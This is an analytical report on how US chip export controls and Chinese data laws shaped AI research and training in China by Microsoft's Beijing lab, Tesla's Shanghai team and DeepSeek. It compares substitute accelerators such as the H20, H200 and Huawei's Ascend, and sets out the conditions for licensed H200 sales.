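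The training run took an estimated 4.8 × 10²² operations, based on six operations per parameter per token for 2 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. A cluster of 64 H100s would finish it in about 25 days.

| Paper | Accelerators | Could the lab have had them in Beijing? |
|---|---|---|
| *Kosmos-2*, June 2023 | 256 V100s, about a day | Yes, BIS never controlled them |
| *Retentive Network*, July 2023 | 512 MI200s | Only if delivered before the controls |
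| *LongRoPE*, February 2024 | 16 A100s | Only if delivered before the controls |
| *rStar-Math*, January 2025 | 80 H100s for two weeks, then 60 A100s | H100s: not without a licence |
| *BitNet b1.58 2B4T*, April 2025 | Laptop processor to run the model | Yes, for running it |
| *rStar2-Agent*, August 2025 | 64 MI300Xs for a week | Not without a licence |

These figures show what single projects used, so the lab as a whole had access to at least that much computing. They also leave out anything Microsoft chose not to publish.

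### Whether scarcity explains the choice of work

None of the six teams trained a model of more than 7 billion parameters from scratch, and three started from models that others had trained. *Retentive Network* and BitNet are about reducing the resources needed to run a model, and both rStar papers are about getting small models to match the results of large ones. One would expect this kind of research from skilled people without enough chips.

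BitNet reduces the computing needed to run a model after it has been trained. Its parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1, so they cannot change by the tiny amounts that training requires. The researchers therefore keep an ordinary high-precision copy of every parameter during training, adjust that copy, and round it each time the model makes a prediction. As a result, training BitNet takes about as much computing as training a normal model of the same size. BitNet would not help a lab that was short of training chips, though it might help a country that was short of chips for running models.

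The lab's interest in efficiency also predates the chip shortage, so scarcity alone does not explain it. In February 2020, more than two years before the first chip rule, its researchers published MiniLM, a method for compressing a large language model into a small one.

Microsoft's researchers in Redmond, near Seattle, are a better comparison because they work for the same company but are not restricted by the export rules. They were also building small models. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model trained in four days on eight A100s, less hardware than any of the Beijing teams used for training. So Microsoft was interested in small models everywhere, probably because they are cheap to offer to customers.

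But the Redmond line of work grew, and by December 2024 it had led to Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Microsoft trained it from scratch on 1,920 H100s over 21 days, according to its published description, which is about 40,000 chip-days. The first round of *rStar-Math* took 1,120 chip-days, and BitNet took an estimated 1,600. Phi-4 therefore used about 36 times as many chip-days as the first and 25 times as many as the second, even though the lab evidently had access to H100s.

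The cost of the chips doesn't explain a difference that large. Eighty H100s for two weeks come to about 27,000 chip-hours, which at the $2 to $3 an hour that cloud companies were charging in early 2025 is $54,000 to $81,000. Microsoft could have afforded to give the lab ten times as much. The papers don't show whether it held back because of export risk or because it wanted its expensive training runs close to headquarters. *LongRoPE* suggests that the second reason played some part. Microsoft used the method in its Phi-3 models, so the lab invented a technique that needed little compute and another team used it in training that needed far more. Large companies often divide research this way for reasons unrelated to export controls.

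The chip rules probably affected the size of the lab's experiments more than their subjects. This is an inference from a handful of papers, though, and losing ambitious staff to Vancouver and to Chinese competitors would have had a similar effect on the lab's publications.

### Amazon's Shanghai lab and IBM's research units

Amazon and IBM did not cite chip controls when their labs left China, though one would expect them to if the controls were driving American labs out.

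Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, opened an AI lab in Shanghai in 2018 and closed it in July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported. Wang Minjie, a scientist there, wrote on social media that the company was dissolving his team because of strategic adjustments amid tension between the United States and China. Amazon said only that it had made a difficult business decision to cut some roles. It had cut hundreds of other jobs at Amazon Web Services that month, and had closed its Kindle bookshop and app store in China in 2023.

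Wang's remark is the closest thing to evidence that chips were a factor, but it is weak evidence. Tension between the two countries includes the chip rules, but also tariffs, data laws and hostile senators. The lab's best-known product was the Deep Graph Library, free software for neural networks that work on networks of connected items, such as shoppers and the goods they buy. These models are usually far smaller than language models, so a shortage of H100s would have hurt that work less than it would hurt Microsoft's.

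IBM's case is even weaker. In August 2024 it told staff that it was closing its main research and development units in China, cutting more than 1,000 jobs. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that an IBM executive blamed growing competition and a shrinking business in the country, and that the company was adding engineers elsewhere, including in Bengaluru, India. IBM's sales in China had fallen by nearly 20% in 2023. The units mostly developed software and computer systems, work that doesn't require a cluster of accelerators.

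In early 2021, IBM had closed its research laboratory in China, which dated from 1995. This was more than eighteen months before BIS first controlled AI chips. American companies could still ship A100s to China at the time, so IBM evidently had reasons other than chip controls for closing the lab.

Microsoft has also closed sites in China. It shut a Shanghai lab for AI and internet-connected devices in early 2025, according to *Microsoft venture Wicresoft to halt China operations, lay off staff, report says*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity that year. That lab was separate from Microsoft Research Asia. Reuters attributed Microsoft's wider pullback to political and trade tension and to Chinese rivals such as the office-software company Kingsoft.

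### Poaching, data laws, politics and company policy

Chinese companies were hiring away Microsoft's engineers long before the chip rules. According to Reuters, staff turnover at Microsoft's China business was roughly 17% a year in the mid-2010s. Alain Crozier, who ran the business until 2021, said he brought it below 10%, partly by offering people work abroad. The Vancouver lab appears to apply the same remedy on a larger scale. The chip rules may also have had some of their effect by helping Chinese companies recruit, because researchers who have to wait for computing time and cannot join the teams working with the newest models are easier to hire away.

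Data laws mainly affect the cloud engineers. TweakTown's *Microsoft is reportedly cutting hundreds of Azure jobs in China*, which covers the third round of cuts in two years, points to tighter rules on both sides, with American limits on data reaching "countries of concern" and the Chinese laws of 2021 on data security and personal information. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 can lead to job cuts even where no accelerator is involved. It restricts employment agreements that would give people in China access to large sets of sensitive personal data about Americans, which an engineer who maintains a cloud service may well need.

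Microsoft came under political pressure over its work in China. At the 2023 hearing, Hawley asked Smith whether he would close the centres in Beijing and Shanghai, and when Smith mentioned how little Microsoft earned in China, Hawley told him that the company could afford to leave. Smith appeared before the House committee in 2024 because Chinese hackers had broken into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including the State Department's. *Microsoft has limited exposure to China, but US lawmakers still raise questions* (Feng, 2024) reported that he defended staying in China as a way to protect American companies' trade secrets and to keep learning from the rest of the world. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department computer systems. In response, Microsoft said within days that it had stopped, without any action by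 BIS.

Microsoft's policy is the hardest cause to separate from the others because the company sets it in response to all of them. It may have restricted GPT-4 in anticipation of export law, to keep a promise to OpenAI, or out of fear of another hearing. Semafor reported that Microsoft had stopped hiring in China by May 2024, and a hiring freeze reduces a lab's output whatever chips its remaining staff can use.

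In January 2026 BIS began to review licences for H200-class chips case by case, which for the first time gave the Beijing lab a realistic chance of owning modern accelerators. The MI300X that its researchers had used in 2025 also falls within the new limits. If the chip rules had been Microsoft's main reason for retreat, the company should have slowed down. In August 2026, however, five people inside the company were still describing a strategy of retreat to Reuters, although Microsoft said that it remained committed to the Chinese market. This is only weak evidence against the chip explanation, because seven months is a short time for a large company to change direction, and it is hard to plan research around a licence that BIS may refuse.

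## Tesla's driving-software training in China

Microsoft's researchers in Beijing could use accelerators in other countries because they trained mostly on text and mathematics problems, which are easy to send across borders. Tesla's engineers in Shanghai work on a driver-assistance system that learns from video, and Chinese rules make it very hard to send the footage Tesla's cars record in China abroad. US export controls also limit the chips Tesla can install in China.

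Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. Tesla calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in China, a name it adopted at regulators' request, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough*.

### Video in Shanghai, chips in the United States

FSD is a neural network that takes in camera images and produces steering and pedal commands. To train it, Tesla needs clips that show both the road and what the driver did, which it gets from its customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla executive, said on the company's January 2025 earnings call that Tesla adds difficult situations from the whole fleet to its training data, including moments when the driver intervened (transcript in Fortune, 2025).

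In May 2021 Tesla said that it would store the data from all cars sold in mainland China inside the country, and its Shanghai data centre opened that October, according to 林 (2026), *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？*. Storing video takes far less hardware than training on it, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not want to train there. *Musk pushes plan for China data to power Tesla's AI ambitions* (Potkin, 2024) reports, citing unnamed sources, that he thought sending the data to the United States was most efficient. Tesla's China team had been seeking permission to do so since 2021.

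By May 2024 Tesla was also planning a training centre in China. One of Potkin's sources said Tesla had talked to Nvidia about chips, and two others said it would need a Chinese partner. Musk had raised the data transfers with China's premier, Li Qiang, the month before.

Meanwhile, Tesla's computing in the United States was growing quickly. Tesla (2025) told investors that its AI training computing had grown more than fivefold in 2024. Its Cortex cluster in Texas had about 50,000 H100s by the end of that year.

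### Musk's "quandary"

On the January 2025 call, Musk said that China did not let Tesla send training video out of the country and that "the U.S. government won't let us do training in China". He called this "a bit of a quandary". (The transcript garbles the first half of the remark, but Semafor's *Tesla ‘in a bind’ over China plans as earnings disappoint* (2025) confirms its meaning.)

Both halves of Musk's statement were too strong. BIS restricts chips, and no US rule forbade an American carmaker to train driving software in China. Tesla could have used chips below the control thresholds or rented local ones, but it had little chance of getting a licence for H100s. Tesla's own training chip, the D1, would not have helped. Its peak of 362 teraflops at 16 bits gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,800, above the threshold, and a company needs a licence to ship even its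 own chips to its own site in China. Musk probably meant that Tesla could not train in China on the scale it wanted.

China required permission for the transfers and had not granted it. Potkin reported that at least five other foreign carmakers had permission to export some data by May 2024, but that none could use it to train AI. That month Shanghai's Lingang area, where Tesla has its factory, announced a pilot scheme for sending certain data abroad without further security checks. Eight months later, Musk said the video was still stuck in China.

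According to Musk, Tesla worked around the problem by training on publicly available online videos of Chinese streets, to teach the network the country's signs and traffic rules, and by adding Chinese bus lanes to a simulator. Cars may use these lanes only at certain hours, and drivers who enter at the wrong time are fined automatically, so the network has to compare the posted hours with the current time.

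These substitutes lack much of what fleet data contains. An internet video shows a street, usually from one camera, but does not record how far the driver turned the wheel or pressed the brake. A simulator can supply those actions, but only for situations its engineers thought to include. Fleet video also captures events that engineers did not expect, such as a cyclist riding the wrong way through a junction.

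On 25 February 2025 Tesla released city-street driving to Chinese customers who had bought FSD. The software still differed from FSD elsewhere, 林 reports. In March Tesla suspended a free month-long trial partway through, which Reuters attributes to missing regulatory approval. Tesla could therefore produce some version of the software without training on Chinese fleet video, and the need for approval delayed its release more than limits on chips did.

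### Why remote access does not work for this data

Logging in to a cluster abroad helps only if the training data can go there. Each step of training on driving video goes roughly like this:

1. The chips load a batch of video clips into their memory.
2. The network predicts what the driver did in each clip.
3. The chips compare the prediction with the driver's real actions.
4. They calculate how to adjust each parameter, pool the results and load the next batch.

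In the first step of training, the chips process the video itself. If the chips are in Texas, Tesla has to send its video of Chinese streets there, even if it deletes the video a second later. An engineer in Shanghai can start the training run remotely, but the data still leaves China.

Tesla cannot avoid China's rules on exporting data by keeping files on a Shanghai server and reading them from Texas. Eight Chinese ministries and agencies issued guidelines on exporting car data in early 2026, which are translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*. Under the guidelines, a company exports data if people or organisations abroad can view or download it, wherever the files are. Because the US rules had long depended on whether a chip crossed a border, while the Chinese rules depend on whether data does, an arrangement can comply with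 one country's rules and break the other's.

A company that wants to export "important data" must pass a government security assessment. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *行稳致远*, list the thresholds for driving data. Any of these is enough:

- video or other data from 100,000 or more cars operating in China
- 2,000 hours of raw footage, or 10 million raw images
- faces at least 32 pixels across, or number plates at least 16, on the shorter side
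- anything that would reveal military sites or certain government offices

Tesla exceeds these limits almost immediately. It sold 389,905 cars in China in the first ten months of 2026, according to Reuters, and 19 seconds of footage from each would total more than 2,000 hours. Blurring faces and number plates would address only one of the thresholds. The guidelines also forbid splitting the data into smaller batches to avoid the assessment.

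Video that counts as mapping data needs a separate approval or map review before the security assessment can begin. 段 and colleagues write that companies normally process such data in China and that exports by this route are limited in practice.

Tesla could use a network in Shanghai to reduce each clip to a short list of numbers describing the scene, then send those to the cluster in Texas for training instead of the video. But the guidelines also cover data derived from footage above the 2,000-hour limit. Tesla could instead train in Shanghai and send only the finished parameters home. Those parameters can also be important data, for instance if exporting them could affect China's technological security or the competitiveness of its industry. The guidelines give no numerical threshold for that test, so a company has to argue each case.

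China's data-export rules also make it harder to fix the software's mistakes. If a Tesla brakes for no reason in Chengdu and an engineer in California opens the clip to find out why, that counts as a data export. An engineer in Shanghai can watch it where the mapping rules allow Tesla to handle the footage.

### What fits on weaker chips

Only part of the training needs Chinese video. Tesla can train a base model in the United States on video from other countries and send it to Shanghai, since BIS never enforced the one rule that would have controlled model parameters. Engineers there can then continue training it on Chinese clips (fine-tuning). Tesla has not published how it divides the work, so the table is an inference from the two sets of rules and from how training works.

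| Work | Chinese fleet video needed? | Computing | Where Tesla can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a base model | No | Very large | United States |
| Fine-tuning it for China | Yes | A small share of the above | China |
| Testing it on recorded Chinese drives | Yes | About a third of training, per clip | China |
| Training one model on all countries' video | Yes | Very large | Neither country, without Chinese approval or many more chips in China |

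Fine-tuning takes less computing than training the base model because it uses fewer clips. If it uses 2% as many, and each clip needs the same amount of computing, a cluster with 2% of the computing power could finish fine-tuning in the time the large cluster took to train the base model. For a large cluster of 50,000 H100s in Texas, the Shanghai cluster would need the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, or at least 3,300 chips just under the control threshold. Engineers can also keep most of the network fixed and adjust only some layers, which avoids part of the work of calculating corrections.

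Testing suits weak hardware even better, because the network only makes predictions, which takes about a third of the computation of training. Each chip can also process its own clips independently, so slow links between chips matter little. Memory is less of a problem than it is for the largest language models, because the finished driving software has to fit on the car's computer.

The Shanghai site would struggle with research that requires training large models repeatedly. On the 2025 call Elluswamy said that Tesla was increasing the size of its models, the length of past video they can use and the computing used to train them. A team that wants to test a new design has to train several versions from scratch, and 2% of the computing would allow few such runs. Tesla would also have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing each time the American team produced a new base model.

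Tesla originally wanted something close to the last row of the table, which is one model trained on all the data. Potkin's sources described a plan to use Chinese data for the global development of FSD. Fine-tuning in Shanghai improves the Chinese version, but drivers in other countries benefit only if Tesla can send what the model has learned out of China.

### The Shanghai training centre in 2026

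Tao Lin (Grace Tao), a Tesla vice-president, confirmed in February 2026 that the company had built an AI training centre in China. According to Gasgoo's *Tesla Establishes AI Training Center in China, Escalating Autonomous Driving Localization Battle*, she said that Tesla's assisted-driving data did not need to leave the country. She said the centre's computing power met current needs but did not disclose how much it had. Global Times' *Reports of Tesla shutting down Shanghai data center 'false'* cites a Chinese newspaper report that the centre is in Lingang and began operating that month.

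Neither Tao nor the reporters covering the remarks named the chips. They are probably not newly licensed H200s, because BIS opened case-by-case review for those only in January 2026. A seller could hardly have obtained a licence, shipped the chips and installed them within a few weeks. Tesla is more likely using chips that were below the export-control thresholds when it bought them, older chips already in China, Chinese chips or rented ones. In each case, Tesla found a lawful way to train in China, which is further evidence that Musk overstated how far American rules prevented it from doing so.

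Tesla's descriptions of the centre's purpose are consistent with fine-tuning. Ren's *Tesla to hike investments in AI, energy* (2026) reports that Tao said at a briefing in Beijing that the centre was dedicated to localising and optimising the driver-assistance system. *Tesla China Deploys Local AI Data Center, Urgently Hires AI Scientists* (2026), from the trade site ChinaEVHome, adds that core training still relied mainly on clusters in the United States and that Tesla was hiring high-performance computing engineers in Shanghai.

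ChinaEVHome's numbers are unreliable. It reports that the Shanghai data centre holds over 30 billion kilometres of driving data and gains about 1.2 million a day, but at that rate collecting 30 billion would take 68 years. Its account of where Tesla does its core training is more plausible, since it is consistent with what Ren reports and the scale of Tesla's spending in Texas.

The size of the computing gap is therefore uncertain, because there is a rough figure for Tesla's American computing but none for the Shanghai centre. Cortex had roughly 50,000 H100s in 2024, which would be 50 times the Shanghai centre's computing power if the centre had the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, or 10 times if it had 5,000. Tesla's American clusters may well have grown since then.

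In August 2026 a social media post claimed that Tesla had emptied its Shanghai data centre and withdrawn the staff. Tesla told Global Times that this was false, that the centre was operating normally and that it was still hiring. It also said it had reported the matter to the police.

On 4 December 2026 Tesla began sending the city-driving software to Chinese customers again, this time with partial approval. Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, the system cannot pass through motorway toll stations, and cars built before 2023 do not qualify. 林 reports that owners identified the software as version 14, though Reuters could not confirm this. If they are right, the Chinese and American software are from the same generation, which is consistent with Tesla adapting a base model from the United States.

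It is unclear from the release how much local training improved the software, because Tesla also had to satisfy regulators on maps, data and road safety. The day before the release, Musk said he expected full approval in China in December. According to Reuters, he has been setting such targets since 2024, and they have repeatedly been missed.

Other foreign carmakers face the same data rules, but little is known about the computing they use for driving software in China. The five with export permission in 2024 were Hyundai, Mazda, Toyota, Volkswagen and Nissan. Unlike Tesla, Volkswagen develops driving software for its Chinese cars in a joint venture with Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company. A local partner can collect the video and train on it without exporting it. The partnership does not get Volkswagen better chips, though, because the location rule applies to a joint venture in China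 as it does to Tesla.

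## Substitute chips: the H800, H20, H200 and Huawei's Ascend

Tesla has not named the chips in its Shanghai training centre, but companies training AI in China have had few options since 2022. Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 to fall just below the US export limits at the time, and the US government later restricted both. The H200 is a standard Nvidia product, and BIS began considering licences for it case by case in January 2026. The main Chinese alternative is the Ascend series from Huawei, an electronics company under US trade sanctions since 2019.

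### The chips compared

The table compares these chips with the H100 and Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin. TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance, and bandwidth is how much data the chip can move each second to and from its own memory or other chips.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | Under licence only; BIS presumed denial until January 2026 |
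| H800 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | March to October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | Early 2024 to April 2025; under licence since mid-2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | Under licence, case by case, since January 2026 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | about 60,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | Barred |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | Barred |
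| Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s | Made in China, sold since 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s | Made in China, scheduled for late 2026 |

The TPP and memory figures for the H20, H200 and B300 match those in the bank MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025). The TPP figures for Rubin and the two Ascend chips are estimates based on published speeds.

Nvidia designed the H800 to pass the link-speed test in the October 2022 rule. It kept the H100's computing speed but cut the speed of the links to 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, so slower links no longer exempted the chip, and sales ended, as Tom's Hardware had predicted in *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800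 and H800 to China*.

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, a full-sized chip with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, the level at which the rule required sellers of a chip that size to notify BIS. The rule did not limit memory, so Nvidia kept it fast. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the company would need a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. Three months later the government promised to grant the licences, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

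The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, with six stacks of newer memory instead of five. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts that TPP at about nine times the permitted maximum, but it seems to use the lower limit of 1,600 that BIS sets for densely built chips, not the usual 4,800.

Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, has a lower TPP than its predecessor, the 910C. The 950DT does about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, according to the Russian site Megaobzor's *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. Its TPP is therefore about 8,000 (1,000 × 8). The 910C does about 750 trillion at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 12,000 (750 × 16). But the 910C cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so engineers who train with 8-bit numbers get more operations per second from the 950DT. The 950DT's links are also about two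 and a half times as fast as the 910C's.

### Which figure limits which work

Pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, depends mostly on arithmetic speed. The chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it can load a block of parameters from memory once and multiply it with all of those tokens. It therefore spends far more time calculating than reading from memory. An H20 does this work at close to a seventh of the speed of an H100.

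Running a finished model is different because the model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read every parameter it uses from memory and does only about two operations with each. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read the whole model about 48 times a second, so it can write at most 48 tokens a second for one user. The limit is 69 for the H200 and 57 for the H20, so the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China is faster than the H100 at this job.

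That advantage shrinks when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them but must do more arithmetic for each additional user. At peak speed, the H20 would reach its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users in this example, and the H100 at about 295. Real chips reach their limits sooner because they also read the stored history of each conversation. An H20 is therefore better suited to a lab that runs a model for its own experiments than to a company with a popular chatbot.

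Processing the user's question is more like pretraining than writing the answer is, because the chip can handle all the question's tokens together. Huawei makes a separate chip for this step, the Ascend 950PR, which has only 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). Huawei intends the 950DT for training and for writing the answer.

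Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts at a task, involves both running the model and training it. The model first generates attempts, often many for each problem, and then the chips adjust its parameters. Generating the attempts can take much of the computing. In the first round of *rStar-Math*, for example, the H100s only generated solutions, which H20s could have done with a much smaller loss of performance than in pretraining.

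The speed of the links between chips limits large clusters, where the chips have to exchange results at every step. Moving 10 gigabytes takes about 11 milliseconds over the H100's links and 25 over the H800's, and that time is lost unless engineers give the chips other calculations to do meanwhile. The difference would hardly matter to a lab that trains models small enough to fit on one chip.

### One training run on equal numbers of chips

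DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took:

**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

Suppose a lab repeats this run on 2,048 chips of a single type, that each chip achieves 35% of its peak speed at 16 bits, and that nothing breaks down. For the H100 that gives:

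**3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,048 × 989 trillion × 0.35) ≈ 4.7 million seconds, or 54 days**

The H200 also takes 54 days, because its arithmetic speed is the same. The H20's peak is 148 trillion operations per second, so the run takes about 360 days. To finish in 54 days, the lab would need about 13,700 H20s, and linking that many would probably lower the share of peak speed that each one achieves.

Assuming that all three chips reach the same share of their peak speed slightly understates the H20's performance. The H20's arithmetic is so slow compared with its memory that it should rarely have to wait for data. Even at 50% of its peak, though, the run would take about 250 days, which is too long because a research team needs to learn from one run before it designs the next.

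On the same assumptions, 2,048 Ascend 950DTs would need about 107 days and 2,048 B300s about 14 days. The Ascend figure is optimistic, because the assumed 35% is typical of Nvidia chips with mature software.

### DeepSeek's H800 run

DeepSeek did the full training run on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report gives a total of 2.79 million chip-hours, of which pretraining took 2.66 million, or about 54 days. The computation done was 35% of what the chips could have done in that time at their peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the H800 is twice as fast, so it used a smaller share of the hardware's capacity than that.

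DeepSeek spent engineering work and part of each chip's capacity compensating for the slow links. Its programmers set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing cores to manage traffic between servers, and wrote the code for this in a low-level language for Nvidia chips to control the hardware more closely. They also arranged the calculations so that chips kept working while data was in transit. The run might have finished sooner on H100s, but it is good evidence that skilled engineers could train a leading model on chips that BIS had meant to be inadequate.

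DeepSeek priced the chip-hours at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million, and many commentators took this as the cost of developing V3. Gregory Allen, in *Written Testimony*, to a House committee, objected that it left out the hundreds of experiments before the final run. He was right about that, and it matters for research sites in particular, because the experiments are most of what a lab does. (He also listed fine-tuning among the omissions, though DeepSeek had counted about 5,000 chip-hours for it.)

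DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons step by step. This took about 147,000 H800-hours, around a twentieth of V3's total. AI companies have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training, which makes the memory bandwidth of chips like the H20 more valuable than it was in 2024.

### Training on Ascend

In April 2025 Huawei researchers published Pangu Ultra, a model of 135 billion parameters that they had trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 of the company's own Ascend chips. By the same six-operations rule, that run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times V3's. Ascend chips can therefore do large-scale pretraining, at least when Huawei, which designs the chips and writes their software, is also training the model.

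The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips after Chinese authorities encouraged it to do so. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips for inference (running the finished model).

By June 2026, Huawei's Ascend chips could handle part of the work of training a large model. A Huawei-led team used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the Shenzhen government (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training follows pretraining and teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The team adjusted all the parameters, which takes more computing than adjusting only a few. The cluster's rated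 performance equalled that of about 760 H100s. Pretraining uses far more data than post-training, so a cluster this size would be too small to pretrain such a model.

STAR Market Daily, a Chinese newspaper, reported on 3 November 2026 that DeepSeek would train its V5 model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that the Ascend 950 would be the core hardware and that training is planned for 2027. If the plan holds, V5 will be DeepSeek's first large model to start its pretraining on Huawei's chips.

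The plan would be a big change, since a former OpenAI researcher has found signs that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard. It also depends on Huawei delivering the chips. Megaobzor reports that DeepSeek has ordered 160,000 of the 950DT for a single data centre, which would equal about 81,000 H100s by TPP, but it describes them as inference chips, so the report is weak evidence about V5. The best reason to take the plan seriously is that the 950DT's faster links and 8-bit arithmetic suit the methods DeepSeek used for V3.

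### The cost of leaving CUDA

The H800, H20 and H200 all run CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, but Ascend chips do not. Most AI researchers write in PyTorch, a free programming toolkit, rather than in CUDA. On Nvidia chips, PyTorch passes each multiplication to a CUDA routine that Nvidia's engineers have spent years making fast. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is called CANN.

Moving a PyTorch program to Ascend can be easy if it uses only common operations. But the point of the research is often to invent a new operation, and someone then has to write a fast version of it for Huawei's chip. Small differences in rounding can also make a training run fail after several days, and the team has to work out whether the fault is in its idea, its code or Huawei's software. DeepSeek's special code for the H800's links would need a complete rewrite.

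The 910C's total processing performance (TPP) is about 76% of the H100's, but the Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek researchers found it performed only 60% as well on inference. Software is a likely cause of the shortfall, because the 910C's memory is nearly as fast as the H100's.

The cost of moving code from Nvidia chips to Ascend hardly depends on how many chips a site has, so it is proportionally largest for small sites. If five engineers, each paid $200,000 a year, spend six months moving a lab's code, the work costs $500,000. Renting 64 chips at $2 an hour each for the same six months costs about $560,000, so the move nearly doubles the lab's bill. For a company with 10,000 chips, it adds less than 1%. The cost also recurs, because other labs mostly publish their code for Nvidia chips, and a team on Ascend has to adapt each program it wants to build on.

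A research site has a further problem if the rest of its company uses Nvidia. Staff in Beijing could not run code from colleagues in Seattle without adapting it, or send back code that ran there at full speed. But large companies can deal with this when they want to. Microsoft's Beijing lab trained models on AMD accelerators, which do not run CUDA either, for both *Retentive Network* and *rStar2-Agent*. The lab could use software that Microsoft and AMD had already invested in.

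Other large Chinese technology companies still depend heavily on CUDA for training, according to Business Standard. This helps explain why they wanted the H200 so much. In December 2025, an executive at a Chinese cloud company told Reuters that leading Chinese models were still trained on Nvidia cards (Business Day, *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips*, 2025).

### The conditions for H200 sales

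Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS wrote the terms into its January 2026 rule. The H200 and AMD's similar MI325X fall within the rule's limits of 21,000 on TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth. The B30A, a half-sized Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed for China, has less memory bandwidth than the H200, at 4 terabytes per second, but its TPP of about 30,000 is over the limit. The B300 exceeds both limits.

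A chip within the limits gets case-by-case review only if the seller also certifies several things to the Bureau of Industry and Security:

- **Supply.** Exports will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Total exports of the product to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what American customers have received for use in the United States.
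- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will check every shipment there. It may test a sample from each batch.
- **Customers.** The buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, keep military users out and protect the site physically.

If the buyer rents the chips out, a further condition bars it and its tenants from sharing the parameters of any model trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. This could be awkward for research labs that want to publish their models' parameters. Microsoft's Beijing lab, for example, has released several models openly. If it trained the next one on licensed H200s rented from a local cloud company, it would probably need BIS's permission to release it openly.

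The volume cap is based on American sales since the chip's launch, so it rises only when American customers buy more. By January 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, and under the cap it could have filled all of those orders only after shipping four million to American customers. The cap also blocks any controlled chip that Nvidia makes specially for China, because such a chip has no American sales.

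The US government takes a quarter of the value of each H200 sale to China through a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way there, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to go to the United States for testing and taxing before being shipped to China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Chinese officials worried someone might tamper with them on the way.

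### How Beijing limited the purchases

China began discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips before the H200 was on offer there. It effectively halted H20 sales around August 2025, weeks after the US government agreed to license them. In September, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. The government also barred state-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

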